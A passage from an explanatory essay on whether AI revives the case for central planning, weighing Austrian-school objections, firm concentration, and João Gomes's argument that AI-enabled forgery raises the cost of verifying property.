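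The economists cite rising concentration in American retailing, and investors who buy and combine small firms, as early evidence. Retailing had been growing more concentrated for decades before modern AI, so that trend is weak evidence of AI's effect. Goldfarb replies that much of the important knowledge is already at headquarters. A franchise owner follows a manual, while the chain's managers know about marketing and supplies. If AI gave the owner that expertise, she might leave the chain.

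Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about firms, a chain of 10,000 cafés differs from a planned economy because it still buys coffee, ovens and buildings at market prices and can use competitors' prices to judge whether it is doing well. A central authority that owned every café, coffee importer and oven factory would lose those prices, as Mises argued. Goldfarb also doubts that the model supports conclusions about socialism.

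*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), published by the Dutch pension investor APG, describes the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu as asking whether AI undermines the strongest argument against central planning. Duncan Foley suggested in 2020 that computers could handle a calculation of the size Mises thought impossible. Boettke and colleagues reply for the Austrian school that producers need knowledge that emerges only as rivals compete. For example, an AI system in a ministry could analyse every cup of coffee sold last year, but it would have no record of how customers would have responded to a cheaper café that the ministry never allowed anyone to open.

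The Austrian reply is strongest for new products. For familiar ones, AI could remove a weakness in Schumpeter's blueprint, in which the board learns of a shortage only after it has happened. Software that tracked every order could change the price of copper within seconds. It could also run experiments, such as opening a few cheap cafés to see what people bought. But the ministry would have to choose the experiments, and officials might avoid those that could embarrass them. Better information also would not make them close a failing factory.

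In the slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson also expect the owners of concentrated businesses to gain political power through lobbying and control of the media, while unions lose bargaining power. Schumpeter, by contrast, predicted that business owners would be too weak to defend their property. If AI leaves a few owners with most of the economy's information and much of its income, central control might grow within private companies, which governments would find harder to take over.

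### The cost of proving who owns what

In *Capitalism may be reinventing socialism* (2026), finance professor João Gomes argues that AI could lead to more central control for reasons unrelated to entrepreneurs. He starts from the fact that private property depends on verification. Money in a bank belongs to a customer because the bank can establish who she is, and a house belongs to its owner because a registry and the courts recognise the claim. AI makes it cheap to imitate a voice or fabricate a document, so proving that people and their claims are genuine may become much more expensive.

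Quantum computers could make payments more expensive to protect by breaking the codes that now secure them. In 2025 several central banks tested a payment system with codes designed to resist quantum computers. The system worked, but checking a signature took about seven times as long as with current codes. Gomes thinks public ledgers such as Bitcoin's do not solve the problem. When North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the ledgers recorded where the money went, but the FBI had to ask exchanges and other companies to block it. Gomes expects pressure towards centralisation because large institutions can verify claims more cheaply and one institution's failure can harm others. He thinks people may need "very powerful institutions simply to preserve private property".

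This argument does not depend on the decline of the entrepreneur. It also does not lead to socialism as Schumpeter defined it, because a central authority that confirms who owns a factory does not decide what the factory makes. Gomes's example is Singapore, where the state owns 75 to 80 per cent of the land while private companies lead its development. The state could use its position as landlord to control production, but for decades it has mostly used it to support a market economy.

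Gomes may also overestimate the burden. A very short delay can still be short when multiplied by seven, and AI can help detect forged documents as well as produce them. He mentions proposed credentials that would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. If such methods stay cheap, AI will create work for banks and registries without giving the state much more power. If they fail, owners themselves will have a strong reason to support a more powerful state, because they would need it to protect their property.
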